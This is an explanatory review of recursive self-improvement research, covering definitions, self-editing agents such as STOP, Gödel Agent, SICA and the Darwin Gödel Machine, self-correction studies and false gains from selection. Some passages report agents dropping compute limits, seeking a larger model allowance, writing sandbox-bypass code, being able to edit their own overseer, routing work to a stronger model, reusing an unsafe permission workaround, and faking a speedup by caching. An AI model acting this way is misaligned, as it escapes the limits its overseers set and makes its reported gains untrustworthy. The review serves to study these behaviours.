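- **R&D automatability:** AI can make technological improvements autonomously, at least as well as human researchers and at equal cost. Companies might still employ people.
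- **Self-sustaining acceleration:** AI systems are sufficient to speed up progress in AI "without any growth in exogenous inputs", such as human labor or computing power for training.
- **Intelligence explosion:** AI capabilities go to infinity in finite time.

Self-sustaining acceleration is the closest of these to the claim of explosive improvement, and it can occur in a laboratory that employs many people, as long as their number stays the same.

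### The definitions against the six conditions

The table shows what each definition requires. The last row gives the term that Cunningham and colleagues prefer, because they do not adopt a definition of recursive self-improvement.

| Definition | Lasting change to itself | Real gain | Better improver | General gains | Independence from people | Returns per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose: a technology that contributes to its own improvement | No, any contribution will do | Yes | No | No | No | No |
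| Loose: Genewein and colleagues | No, a new model will do | Yes, faster research | Only at the upper end | No | Only at the upper end | Left open |
| Middle: *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* | Yes | Not in the wording | No, but the revised system must take part in later improvement | No | No, participation is enough | No |
| Middle: Gong and colleagues | Yes | Not for every change | Yes in the general definition; "recursive development" needs only a change | No | No, a separate property | No |
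| Middle: *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* | Yes | A separate claim | Must change; a gain is a separate claim | No | The system must generate the changes | No |
| Middle: *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* | Yes | Yes, on new failures | Yes, and it must then improve itself | No | No | One further gain |
| Strict: Anthropic | No, a successor will do | Implied | Not stated | No, but expected to follow | Yes | Left open |
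| Strict: Conitzer | No, a new system will do | Yes, at each step | Each system must build a better one | No | Yes, though he asks how much help is allowed | Some gain at each step |
| Strict: Chen and colleagues, open-ended kind | Yes | No fixed measure | The criteria or machinery must change | No | Yes | No |
| Separate term: Cunningham and colleagues, self-sustaining acceleration | No | Yes | Yes, in effect | No, narrow gains can be enough | No, but human labor may not grow | Yes, the defining condition |

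No present-day definition in the table requires gains in general ability, although Good's machine had to surpass people at every intellectual activity. Cunningham and colleagues consider the possibility that AI systems get better at optimizing the benchmarks of AI research without getting better at broader, economically valuable work, whereas Anthropic expects that a system able to automate AI research would have skills that transfer to the rest of science. Two people could therefore agree that a laboratory had met any of these definitions and still disagree about whether the effects would be noticeable outside it.

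## How the self-rewriting agents of 2023 to 2025 work

Applying any of the middle definitions to an agent requires knowing which parts of it can change, what proposes the changes, and what decides which changes are kept. Six well-known systems from 2023 to 2025 differ on all three points. Their developers ran them on models such as GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer models have since replaced, so each score measures what a loop added to a particular model at the time and is a poor guide to how well such agents perform now.

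### STOP

*Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues, 2023) describes a short Python program, the seed improver, that improves other programs. It takes a program that attempts some task, a utility function (code that scores such programs), and access to a language model. It prompts the model for several better versions, scores them, and returns the highest-scoring one.

The improver is itself a program, so it can be its own input. For that it needs a utility function that scores improvers, which Zelikman and colleagues call the meta-utility. They give the improver a set of ordinary tasks, each with a weak starting solution, and average the scores of the solutions it returns:

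**meta-utility of *I* = average, over the tasks, of *u*(*I*(*u*, *s*, *L*))**

Here *I* is the improver, *L* is the language model, and each task consists of a utility function *u* and a starting solution *s*. In each round, the current improver works on its own code and returns the version with the best meta-utility it found, which then runs the next round. STOP carries only one improver forward, so a bad rewrite can make later rounds worse.

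Scoring takes a lot of computation because each proposed rewrite has to be run on several tasks, and each run queries the model. Suppose the improver proposes four rewrites of itself, tries each on five tasks, and asks the model for four solutions per trial. Choosing one rewrite then takes 80 solutions. Zelikman and colleagues therefore limited how often an improver could call the model, how many answers it could request per call, and how often it could use the utility function.

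The researchers first wrote the limits into the seed improver's prompt, but GPT-4 often left them out when it revised the improver. Where nothing enforced the limits, versions that ignored them scored higher, so the loop selected those versions. The researchers then moved the limits into the description of the utility function, which is not part of the code under revision. In at least one proposal, the new code tried to create a second connection to the model with a larger allowance. Zelikman and colleagues also examined 10,000 rewrites of the seed improver, and 0.42% of those by GPT-4 contained code to bypass a sandbox, which restricts what a program can do.

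The main test of STOP was a puzzle called learning parity with noise. A program sees strings of ten bits, each labeled based on whether a hidden subset of its positions contains an odd or even number of ones. Some of the labels are wrong, and the program has to label new strings. Guessing gets half of them right, and the solutions the seed improver produced with GPT-4 got about 61%. Over five runs of STOP, the average score on new puzzles was higher after one to three rounds than at the start. An improver from the fourth round of one run also beat the seed improver on five other tasks, including the same puzzle without wrong labels, where it scored 81.7% against 59.3%.

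The improved versions resembled search methods from computer science. Some kept a shortlist of the best solutions so far and built on them, while others improved one function at a time or made the model's answers less random as the budget ran out. GPT-4 proposed one method similar to a technique published after GPT-4's training data ended in 2021. The results depended heavily on the base model, and with GPT-3.5 only three of 25 runs gained at least 3%.

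The base model, the tasks, the utility functions and the number of rounds all stay fixed. STOP has the clearest recursive structure of the six, because the program that makes the edits is also the one being edited. But the loop selects improvers for how well they improve puzzle solutions, and Zelikman and colleagues point out that such an improver need not be better at improving itself.

### Automated Design of Agentic Systems

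*Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (Hu, Lu and Clune, 2024) presents Meta Agent Search, an algorithm that separates the designer from the agents it designs. GPT-4, the "meta-agent", writes new task agents, which use the cheaper GPT-3.5 to answer questions. The meta-agent can write any prompts and workflow, as long as they fit into one Python function that takes a question and returns an answer. A framework of under 100 lines provides basic functions, such as calls to the model.

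In each cycle the meta-agent reads an archive of earlier agents and their scores, which the researchers initially fill with known designs. It describes an idea for a new agent, writes the code, and reviews the draft twice to make sure the idea is new. The system then scores the agent on validation questions, which guide the search and are separate from the final test. If the code crashes, the meta-agent can try up to five times to repair it. The system then adds the new agent and its score to the archive.

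The archive keeps every design, even weak ones, which helped in a run on ARC, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few examples. The best agent used an elaborate method of criticizing and refining its answers. Hu and colleagues traced this method to ideas from iterations 5, 11 and 12, none of which brought high scores right away.

After 30 iterations on each of four question-answering benchmarks, the best discovered agents beat every hand-designed agent in the comparison. On mathematics problems in several languages, the best discovered agent scored 53.4% and the best hand-designed one 39.0%. The gain was much smaller on graduate-level science questions (34.6% against 31.6%). Hu and colleagues suspect that GPT-3.5 lacked the knowledge needed for those questions, which no workflow could supply.

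In Meta Agent Search, by contrast, the improver is a meta-agent that stays the same. *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* (2025) reduces the loop to four operations: select some of the archive, sample a new agent from the meta-agent, evaluate it, and add it to the archive. Later proposals could still be better than early ones, because the archive grows with every pass and gives the meta-agent more examples to read. Someone who counted the archive as part of the improver could claim that the improver had changed, but Hu and colleagues don't claim this and leave improving the meta-agent to future work.

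### Gödel Agent

A fixed improver is what Yin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Gödel Agent*, set out to remove. They describe the difference with two update rules. Let *π* be the part of the agent that solves tasks, *I* the improver, *r* the latest score, and *g* a goal written in plain language. With a fixed improver, each step changes only the solver:

**πₜ₊₁ = *I*(πₜ, *r*ₜ)**

In Gödel Agent, each step can change both:

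**πₜ₊₁, *I*ₜ₊₁ = *I*ₜ(πₜ, *I*ₜ, *r*ₜ, *g*)**

The improver appears on both sides of the second rule, so the next step may use different code to decide what to change.

The agent edits itself while it is running. A Python program keeps its functions in memory, and code can replace one of them without restarting the program, a technique known as monkey patching. But a program already inside a loop keeps running the old loop even if the agent rewrites it. Yin and colleagues therefore made the main function call itself at the end of each step, so that each new call uses the latest code.

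The agent starts with four essential actions:

- read its own current code from memory;
- run the solver on validation questions and get a score;
- write new code for the solver, for the improver, or for both;
- call the improvement function again.

The agent also gets tools for thinking before it acts, recovering from errors, running code and calling language models. Removing error recovery lowered its score on the mathematics benchmark from 64.2% to 49.4%, and removing the thinking step instead lowered it to 50.8%. Removing the tool for running code or the one for calling models lowered the score less, because the agent could write a replacement.

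The agent reads its score and decides, without any outside rule, whether to continue from the new code or return to an earlier version. As a result, its performance is uneven. In 100 trials on the mathematics benchmark, 92% had a temporary drop in performance and 4% ended unexpectedly, typically because the agent had broken its own improvement code. In 14% of trials, the final agent was worse than the initial one.

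Yin and colleagues used the same four benchmarks as Hu and colleagues, and took the scores of the competing methods from their paper. The second column shows the best hand-designed agent on each benchmark:

| Benchmark | Best hand-designed | Meta Agent Search | Gödel Agent, GPT-3.5 only | Gödel Agent, no restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension (F1 score) | 65.8 | 79.4 | 80.9 | 90.5 |
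| Mathematics in several languages (%) | 39.0 | 53.4 | 64.2 | 90.6 |
| Questions from many subjects (%) | 65.9 | 69.6 | 70.9 | 87.9 |
| Graduate-level science (%) | 31.6 | 34.6 | 34.9 | 55.7 |

The fair comparison is in the GPT-3.5 column, where Gödel Agent is clearly ahead of Meta Agent Search in mathematics and the differences on the other three benchmarks are within the margins of error. The scores in the last column are high mainly because the agent, when unrestricted, sometimes rewrote itself to send the questions to GPT-4o, a more powerful model. That is a lasting change to the agent's code and it raises the score, but the added ability came from the company that trained GPT-4o.

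Something similar happened in a case study on the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers with arithmetic to make 24. After six failed attempts to improve a solver based on a language model, the agent replaced it with an ordinary search program that solved every puzzle. In other runs, it kept the language model and added a code-based check, which improved performance by more than 10%, and a second attempt with more data, which improved it by more than 15%. It also changed its improver to produce more detailed error reports and try several changes at once. The case study does not separately report the effect of those changes to the improver.

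*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a paper on automated algorithm design, groups Gödel Agent with *Hyperagents* as systems whose procedure for making modifications is itself editable. In the restricted version, the base model, the goal and the benchmark that supplies the score stay fixed.

### SICA

SICA, the agent that Robeyns and colleagues built, edits its own code files between runs instead of changing its code in memory. Its initial codebase includes tools to open, close and overwrite files and to run commands, along with several sub-agents to which the main agent can assign parts of a problem. It also includes an overseer, a language model that checks on the agent every 30 seconds and can send it a message or stop it. The agent may edit all of this, including the overseer.

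In each cycle, the system runs its newest version on a set of benchmarks, stores the results in an archive and picks the best version so far. That version reads the archive, chooses one improvement and writes it into its own code to create the next version, which can take about an hour. A version that does worse than its predecessors stays in the archive as a record but does not make the next edit.

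"Best" means the highest utility, which includes speed and cost as well as correct answers:

***U* = 0.5 × score + 0.25 × (1 − cost/$10) + 0.25 × (1 − time/300 seconds)**

The formula caps cost at $10 per problem. After 300 seconds the system cancels the attempt and halves the attempt's utility. A typical attempt by SICA cost about $2 and took about two minutes, which makes a solved problem worth 0.85 and an unsolved one 0.35, so solving problems matters most. But an agent that gave up immediately at no cost would get 0.5, about the same as one that solved the problem using nearly all the money and time allowed. A version could also become the editor because it was cheaper, even if it solved no more problems.

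Robeyns and colleagues ran 15 iterations for about $7,000, mostly using Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The share of 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks solved rose from 17% to a peak of 53% and ended at 51%. On 50 programming-contest problems, it rose from 65% to 71%. The researchers attribute much of the early improvement to features that made file editing faster and cheaper. Those features helped partly because the five-minute limit had held down the first version's score.

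The other two benchmarks tested file editing and finding where a program defines a name. SICA wrote both when the researchers prompted it to, so the agent built part of its own evaluator. People still chose what to test, and the utility formula, the base models and the rule for picking the editor stayed fixed.

Robeyns and colleagues struggled to get the agent to propose new ideas. The first few features tended to set the theme for later ones, so a run that focused early on, for example, storing open files could keep producing variations of that idea. Always returning to the best version probably makes this worse, because every edit starts from the same small part of the archive.

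### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang and colleagues let the search return to any working agent in the archive. The editable part of the Darwin Gödel Machine is again the codebase of a coding agent, which starts with a command-line tool and a simple file editor. One pass of the algorithm goes as follows:

1. Choose a parent from the archive, at random but with better odds for agents that score well and have few children.
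2. Give a separate model, OpenAI's o1, the parent's code and the record of a task it failed. The model proposes one general improvement and writes it up as a request to a programmer.
3. Have the parent carry out the request on a copy of its own code. The edited copy is its child.
4. Test the child in stages, with more tasks for the more promising agents.
5. Add the child to the archive if its code runs and it can still edit a codebase, whether or not it beats its parent. Discard it otherwise.

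The odds in step 1 come from a formula. If *α* is the fraction of test tasks that an agent solved, and *n* is the number of its children that can still edit code, the agent's weight in the draw is:

**weight = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(*α* − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + *n*)**

An agent with no children gets a weight of 0.5 if it solves 50% of the tasks and about 0.05 if it solves 20%, so the better agent is about ten times as likely to be the next parent. Once the better agent has nine or ten working children, its weight also falls to about 0.05, and the two are equally likely to be chosen. The formula uses the number of children as a sign of how much the search has already explored an agent, so a parent whose edits keep producing working agents becomes less likely to edit again. According to the survey by Ren and colleagues, a later system, the Huxley–Gödel Machine, guides its search by measuring how productive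 an agent's whole line of descendants is.

Step 2 limits how much of the improver can change. Zhang and colleagues write in the body of the paper that the parent analyzes its own test logs and proposes the next feature, but they explain in the appendix that o1 does this, because they found that it reasoned better than the other models available. They see no fundamental obstacle to letting the agent do it instead.

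For SWE-bench, step 4 begins with ten tasks to check whether the child can still edit code. A child that passes gets 50 more. If it solves over 40% of the 60 and ranks among the two best agents in the archive, it gets another 140, for a total of 200. Only 51.3% of the agents in the SWE-bench run could still edit code, so the first stage saved a lot of money by ending the tests of broken agents early.

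The archive let good agents descend from ones that had scored worse than their parents. The line that led to the best SWE-bench agent included two such children, at iterations 4 and 56. A rule that kept only improvements, like the one in the invented coding-agent example, would have discarded both. Zhang and colleagues also tested a version that always chose the best agent as the parent, as SICA does, and it reached 39.7% on SWE-bench. Another version, which had no archive and always edited the latest working agent, reached 23.0%.

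With the archive, the score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% over 80 iterations. The final agent had the better file editor, made several attempts at each task, and used a model to pick the best one. It scored about as well as the best open-source agent whose results the benchmark's maintainers had checked, but below the best commercial agents. The run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. Testing one agent on 60 tasks cost around $350, so testing probably accounted for most of the total.

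The second benchmark, Polyglot, has programming tasks in several languages. The score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks that guided the search. Zhang and colleagues then ran the first and best agents on the whole benchmark, where they scored 14.2% and 30.7%. These scores are the better estimate because most of the tasks had not influenced which agents were kept. The published SWE-bench figures have no such check on the full benchmark. Three runs on Polyglot averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so the gain on the search tasks did not depend on one lucky run.

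In the Polyglot experiment, the agents also solved test problems with one base model, OpenAI's o3-mini, and edited their own code with another, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This weakens the assumption that better coding scores mean better self-editing, because the scores measure how well the scaffold works with o3-mini, while self-editing depends on how well it works with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The base models stay fixed throughout, as do the benchmarks, the diagnosis prompt, and the rules for choosing parents and admitting children.

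### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, from 2025, searches for better versions of programs that its users want to improve, and does not edit its own code. It belongs in this group because some of those programs help run the computers on which its base models depend.

According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), a person first gives AlphaEvolve instructions, an initial program, and an evaluator that scores any later version. AlphaEvolve then puts existing programs from a database into prompts and has language models write modified versions of the programs. It runs the new programs through the evaluator and adds the highest-ranked correct ones to the database.

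AlphaEvolve also keeps its database varied so that it doesn't fill up with near-copies of one good solution. It can evolve several populations separately, or keep the best program of each type, such as the best short program and the best long one. The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive serves the same purpose.

The user's work continues after the setup. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of mathematicians and scientists who used the system, describes experts who spent many months adjusting their experiments because early results revealed constraints they had not thought to specify. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), a paper on the system's mathematical results, also notes that the user typically provides the evaluator.

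Unlike the other agents, AlphaEvolve has no single benchmark score. *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025), a survey of scientific agents, lists AlphaEvolve's improvements to data-center scheduling, a core matrix-multiplication routine, circuit designs and compiler-generated code. Training a large language model consists largely of multiplying matrices, so a faster routine reduces training time. Robeyns and colleagues write that these results may speed up the training of the model that AlphaEvolve runs on.

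If AlphaEvolve is part of a self-improvement loop, the loop is long. AlphaEvolve speeds up part of the computing stack, Google uses the savings to train its next model, and AlphaEvolve then runs on that model and proposes better code. The first step has happened, but the later ones depend on people's decisions. A faster routine by itself only produces the same model sooner, and the model gets better only if Google uses the saved computing time for more training or more experiments. Even then, it would be hard to separate AlphaEvolve's contribution from everything else that went into the new model.

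Other groups have since built similar systems. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports that its open-source evolutionary coding agent matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks, though the comparison could not give both systems the same budget.

### The six systems side by side

People chose the base models and the goals in every case. The agents differ most in what proposes an edit and whether that proposer can change.

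| System | What can change | What proposes a change | What scores it | What survives | Can the improver change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STOP | The improver's code | The current improver, using GPT-4 | Average score of the solutions it produces | One version per round | Yes |
| Meta Agent Search | The code of new task agents | A GPT-4 meta-agent | Validation questions | Every agent, with its score | No |
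| Gödel Agent | All of its running code | The agent itself | Validation questions | Whatever the agent decides to keep | Yes |
| SICA | The agent's codebase | The best version so far | Four benchmarks, plus time and cost | Every version, but only the best one edits | Yes |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's codebase | o1 has the idea and the parent writes the code | Coding tasks, in up to three stages | Every agent that can still edit code | The part that writes the code can; the part that has the idea cannot |
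| AlphaEvolve | The user's program | Language models, working from earlier programs | The user's evaluator | High-ranking programs of varied types | Only through a new base model |

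## Lasting change compared with correcting a single answer

SICA, the Darwin Gödel Machine and the other systems above keep code when a cycle ends, and later cycles build on it. In many other methods that people call self-improving, a language model reviews its own answer and writes a better one, but nothing carries over to the next question. These methods don't meet the first condition, a lasting change.

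### Generate, critique and revise

According to Chen and colleagues, two methods from 2023, Self-Refine and Reflexion, established the standard loop for improving an answer. In Self-Refine, a model writes an answer, critiques it, and then answers again with the critique in its prompt. Suppose the coding agent from the first section patches a bug, notices that the patch fails on empty files, and writes a second patch that handles them. The critique existed only in the text the model was reading, which the software discards when the task ends. The agent's weights, prompts and tools are unchanged, so it can make the same mistake on the next bug report.

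In Reflexion, an agent writes a reflection in plain language after a failed attempt, stores it in memory, and uses it in later attempts, according to *From Hallucination to Structure Snowballing* (2026). If the software deletes the reflection once the agent solves the task, nothing lasts. If the agent still has the reflection and reads it while working on a different bug report, the agent has changed itself. The same reflection can therefore contribute to a one-time correction or a lasting change, depending on where the software saves it and when the agent reads it again.

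### The 2023 finding on self-correction

Early papers reported that having a model review its answer raised scores by about 7 points on grade-school mathematics and 15 on common-sense questions. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, suspected that much of the gain came from outside information. They prompted models to answer a question, review the answer, and answer again using the review, for up to two rounds. In one version, the researchers checked each answer against the correct one and stopped the loop once they matched. In the other, the model decided whether to keep its answer.

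| Test and model | First answer (%) | Stopped when correct (%) | Unaided, one round (%) | Unaided, two rounds (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics, GPT-3.5 | 75.9 | 84.3 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| Grade-school mathematics, GPT-4 | 95.5 | 97.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| Common-sense questions, GPT-3.5 | 75.8 | 89.7 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| Common-sense questions, GPT-4 | 82.0 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| Questions needing several facts, GPT-3.5 | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
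| Questions needing several facts, GPT-4 | 49.0 | 59.0 | 49.0 | 43.0 |

If the loop stops once the answer is correct, the model cannot replace that answer with a wrong one, so the score cannot fall. Without this stopping rule, no score rose. On the mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer about three-quarters of the time, and when it changed an answer, it more often replaced a right one with a wrong one than the reverse. Some of the smaller drops could be due to chance, because the researchers tested GPT-4 on only 200 questions per set, and on 100 for the last set.

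Huang and colleagues also found that, in a writing task from the Self-Refine paper, the prompt for revising the text gave clearer instructions than the prompt for writing it. When they put those instructions into the first prompt, the model scored 81.8 on its first try, and revision lowered the score to 75.1.

### What reasoning models do

Since then, companies have trained reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer and often check it as they go. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) examined how eight of these models solved mathematics problems in *First Try Matters*. They used another model to find each possible answer in the working and compared it with the next. Over 90% of the later checks left the answer unchanged, and in most cases fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The text after the first answer made up 17% to 48% of the total but raised accuracy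 by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

The models can still catch their own mistakes, but they may do so mostly before they reach an answer. According to *FoE* (2026), 67.1% of the reflections on errors in a reasoning model's first solution truly corrected the error. In later solutions to the same problem, 64.2% of these reflections were fake corrections, 31.1% left the error in place, and less than 5% truly corrected it.

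A model that is usually right also has more to lose from revising. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, expresses the change in accuracy as

**change = (1 − *a*) × *r* − *a* × *h***

where *a* is the share of first answers that are right, *r* is the share of wrong answers that revision fixes, and *h* is the share of right answers that it breaks. The reasoning model Phi-4-reasoning-plus initially solved 1,220 of 1,319 grade-school problems. Revision fixed 27 of its 99 wrong answers, or 27%, and broke 31 of the right ones, which is only 2.5%. The total still fell to 1,216. Another reasoning model, which started with 1,049 right answers, gained 6.5 points. Across 29 open-weight models, some of them reasoning models, revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 settings on a reading test, 10 of 28 on the mathematics problems, and 9 of 26 on a test of causal inference.

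Revision works best when a model can easily check its answer. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) used a puzzle that asks for true-or-false values satisfying a logical formula, which are hard to find but easy to check. With no outside feedback, a second pass removed about two-thirds of the errors on average across five models, and it rarely spoiled a correct answer. The strongest model's accuracy rose from 97% to 100% on the puzzle, but only from 80.9% to 82.3% on a set of open-ended reasoning problems.

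The 2023 result therefore does not hold for every task, but unaided revision still adds little when first answers are usually right or hard to check. Even a model that corrected every error would start its next task unchanged unless something saved what it had learned.

### Forms of change by how long they last

Chen and colleagues arrange improvements made during use by their persistence. Adding changes made in training gives five forms:

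| Form | What changes | How long it lasts | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revised output | One answer | Until the task ends | Self-Refine |
| Weights adapted during use | The model's weights, for the current question or session | Until the session ends | Test-time training |
| Stored memory and skills | Notes and instructions that the agent can look up | Until the agent or a person deletes or replaces them | A saved debugging procedure |
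| Edited scaffold | Prompts, tools and control code | Until a later edit replaces them | SICA's tool for finding definitions |
| Retrained weights | The base model | As long as anyone uses the model or builds on it | STaR, Self-Rewarding Language Models |

A change to a model's weights lasts only if the new weights are kept. Test-time training adjusts a model for a single question or session, and if the software then restores the original weights, the adjustment is lost, whereas even a one-line note saved by the agent would remain.

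STaR and Self-Rewarding Language Models update the weights in a separate training phase, so the changes last. In STaR, a model writes step-by-step solutions to problems with known answers. The developers keep the solutions that reach the right answer, train the model on them, and repeat the process with the trained model. In Self-Rewarding Language Models, the model writes several answers to each request and grades them itself, and training makes it more likely to produce answers like those it graded highly. Because the same weights produce and grade the answers, training can also change how the model grades.

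Training can also make self-correction a lasting skill. *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection* (2026) had models critique their own reasoning, filtered the critiques using known answers, and trained the models on those that remained. The models then reasoned more accurately and corrected themselves better, although small models gained little. Chen and colleagues find that self-training across the field also depends on checking. It works where a program can check the answers, as in mathematics and code, and gets worse where it cannot.

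Mistakes can last too. Gong and colleagues describe two coding agents that use the same unsafe workaround to get past a permission check. One keeps nothing, while the other saves the workaround as a skill, gets a high score for the task, and reuses the workaround in later work. A model trained on records of that work might learn the same shortcut. Only the second agent's error satisfies the first condition.

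### Memory files, cached solutions and archives

A memory file is part of the scaffold, so an agent that adds a note to it has literally changed itself. Suppose the coding agent records that one project's tests fail unless a database is running. The note counts as a lasting change only if the agent reads it before working on that project again, because otherwise it doesn't affect later tasks.

A cached solution is harder to classify. The agent could save its patch for each of the 100 bug reports and reuse it whenever the same report came back. Its score on those reports would rise and stay up, but it would do no better on new ones. The agent would only be storing corrected answers, a trivial improvement that saves it from solving the same problem twice. A saved method for finding a certain kind of bug is different because the agent can use it on code it has never seen.

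An agent can also learn caching as a method. In *Beyond Final Scores*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) had models write down lessons from one engineering task and use them on others. Gemini 3.1 Pro learned a technique it called "semantic mocking" from its first task. It then had to speed up SHA-256, a function that turns data into a short fixed-length code. It computed the result during the warm-up and returned the saved copy during the timed test. Its best score rose by 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1. The lesson lasted and affected a later task, so it meets the first condition, but the gain was not real because the function was no faster.

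SICA and the Darwin Gödel Machine each keep an archive of agents, where an edit creates a new version and leaves the existing ones unchanged. An edit lasts if the system goes on to use a version that contains it. If the search ends by returning the version it started with, the system has not changed, however many edits it tried. Picking the highest score from a large archive favors versions that scored well by luck, which is a reason to doubt the size of the gain but not whether the edit lasts.

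Choosing the best version of an agent is different from choosing the best of many answers. *Rethinking Self-Evolving Agent Skills* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2026) compared the two using skills, which are written instructions that an agent follows for a certain kind of task. On spreadsheet problems, GPT-5.5 scored 50.5% with the starting skill and 85.8% with an improved one. Repeated attempts with the starting skill raised the score to only 54.8%, even though a problem counted as solved if any attempt was right. The improved skill included instructions to write the results, reopen the file and check the cells, and extra attempts rarely produced that whole procedure by chance. On questions about web search results, repeated attempts almost matched the improved skill (77.5% against 77.9%) because that skill mostly concerned how to word the answer. But the repeated attempts did not improve the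 starting skill, so the model would need them again for every new question.

### Whether a stored change helps

An agent may save the wrong lesson, or save a useful one and then fail to look it up, apply it where it does not fit, or keep it after it is out of date. The length of a memory file or the number of saved skills is therefore weak evidence of improvement. A better test is to run the same later task with and without the stored material.

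*PAST-Bench* (Xue, Ding and colleagues, 2026) does this for personal agents, which help the same user over many sessions. Its 26 scenarios contain 204 sessions in total. In a typical scenario, the agent learns a preference, a procedure or a corrected fact, and the software then clears the conversation. A later session requires that knowledge without restating it. The researchers run the later session twice, with the same prompt, tools and grading, but in one run the agent cannot access anything it saved.

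With an agent framework called Hermes, all seven base models scored 0.13 to 0.24 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, when they could use their stored experience. With one base model held fixed, stored experience raised scores by 0.12 or 0.13 in three of the four existing frameworks but lowered them by 0.08 in the fourth, Agent-Zero.

The largest of these gains reflect access to information more than ability. The seven models gained 0.23 to 0.37 on tasks that depended on a remembered fact, such as a user's preference, which an agent without its memory had little chance of guessing. They gained 0.03 to 0.19 on tasks that required repeating a multi-step procedure, where a gain is closer to getting better at the work.

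To check whether the saved material caused the gains, Xue and colleagues also looked in the logs for evidence that the agent had saved the right thing, retrieved it and used it. Hermes and another framework, nanobot, each gained 0.13, but nanobot's logs showed no consistent pattern of writing something down and then reading it. The researchers say this log evidence does not prove cause, and they propose deleting or corrupting a saved item to see whether the agent's behavior changes. They regard reuse of experience as a foundation for recursive self-improvement, but not as all of it.

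Stored knowledge can also go out of date. *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (2026) tested 20 models in 18 interactive environments whose rules changed without notice. Saving experience helped overall, but after a change the agents often updated only part of what they had saved. Some failed even when their notes were correct.

Liu and colleagues followed skills through repeated rounds of revision. They tested GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4-Pro on up to five benchmarks each, for a total of 14 model-benchmark pairs. In each round, a model attempted about 40 practice tasks, read records of the results, and proposed up to four edits to its skill. The loop kept the new version unless it scored lower on a separate set of validation tasks. Of 388 proposed versions, only 55 differed from the previous version and set a new best score.

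The final choice was a revised skill in 11 of the 14 combinations and the original skill in the other three. On held-out questions, nine of the 11 revised skills beat the original by 0.5 to 37.7 points, and the other two scored 0.4 and 6.6 points lower. The larger loss came from a skill for advanced mathematics questions that had gained 5.7 points on the validation tasks. Both of the harmful skills would have stayed in use if the researchers had relied only on validation scores.

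A reasonable lesson can make a model perform worse. DeepSeek V4-Pro reviewed eight of its own successful answers to multiple-choice mathematics questions and proposed an edit to its instructions. Among other changes, the edit called for the full text of the chosen option instead of its letter. The model's validation score fell from 40.0 to 11.4, and the edit was rejected. All 11 of the chosen skills came from runs in which the model could see its failures, not just its successes.

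Li and colleagues tested whether the experience an agent gains during a long engineering task, such as speeding up a program or improving a small model, helps it continue that task. They stopped agents running on seven models about halfway through and had each continue in two ways. In one, the agent kept everything it had learned. In the other, they restarted it, deleted its notes, and removed the comments from its code, leaving only the half-finished solution. They then compared the next version saved in each case. Keeping the experience raised the average score for six of the seven models, with changes ranging from −0.013 to +0.145.

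That comparison concerns a single task, so an agent could benefit without any lasting change. A more relevant experiment for the first condition had models write lessons from a finished task and use them on different tasks. The lessons changed the average score by between −0.017 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and +0.093 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek V4-Pro's lessons were general advice about checking constraints, testing changes and undoing bad ones. Without them, 13 of its 57 attempts scored zero, and with them none did. Claude Opus 4.7 carried over a more specific trick, saving results for reuse, and spent six rounds applying it to inputs that almost never repeated, which made the program do extra work without saving any.

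## Showing that the gain is real

When a loop keeps its highest-scoring version, that version may have scored highest only by luck. The score can also rise because the loop has found a weakness in the grader, or because the new version uses more computing on each task. The second condition, a real gain, requires researchers to rule out all three explanations.

### A loop in which nothing improves

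Suppose the invented coding agent always solves 32 of its 100 bug reports, never solves 52, and has an even chance of solving each of the other 16, because the base model's answers vary from run to run. It solves 40 on average, and the standard deviation of its score is 2. The improver now proposes 99 edits, none of which changes any of these chances. The team keeps every edit that makes the agent score higher than the current version.

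Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, calculated what such a loop would report. The starting version and the 99 proposals produce 100 scores, and the loop accepts a proposal only when its score is the highest so far. Since every score comes from the same distribution, the second has a 1 in 2 chance of being the highest so far, the third a 1 in 3 chance, and so on. The expected number of accepted changes is therefore

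**1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 ≈ 4.2**

The reported gain is the highest of the 100 scores minus the first. If the noise follows a normal distribution, the highest of 100 draws is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. With a standard deviation of 2 points, the false gain is 2.51 × 2, or about 5 points. The team would report a rise from about 40 to about 45 and attribute it to four accepted edits, although the agent still solves 40 on average and its expected gain on new bug reports is zero.

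| Useless proposals tried | Expected number accepted | Expected false gain, with noise of 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2.9 | 4.0 |
| 99 | 4.2 | 5.0 |
| 1,000 | 6.5 | 6.5 |

The size of the false gain depends on how many candidates the loop scores in total, regardless of how it divides them into rounds. About half of the 4.2 acceptances come in the first ten proposals, so the score climbs quickly and then levels off. A loop that made real improvements, starting with the easy ones, would produce a similar curve.

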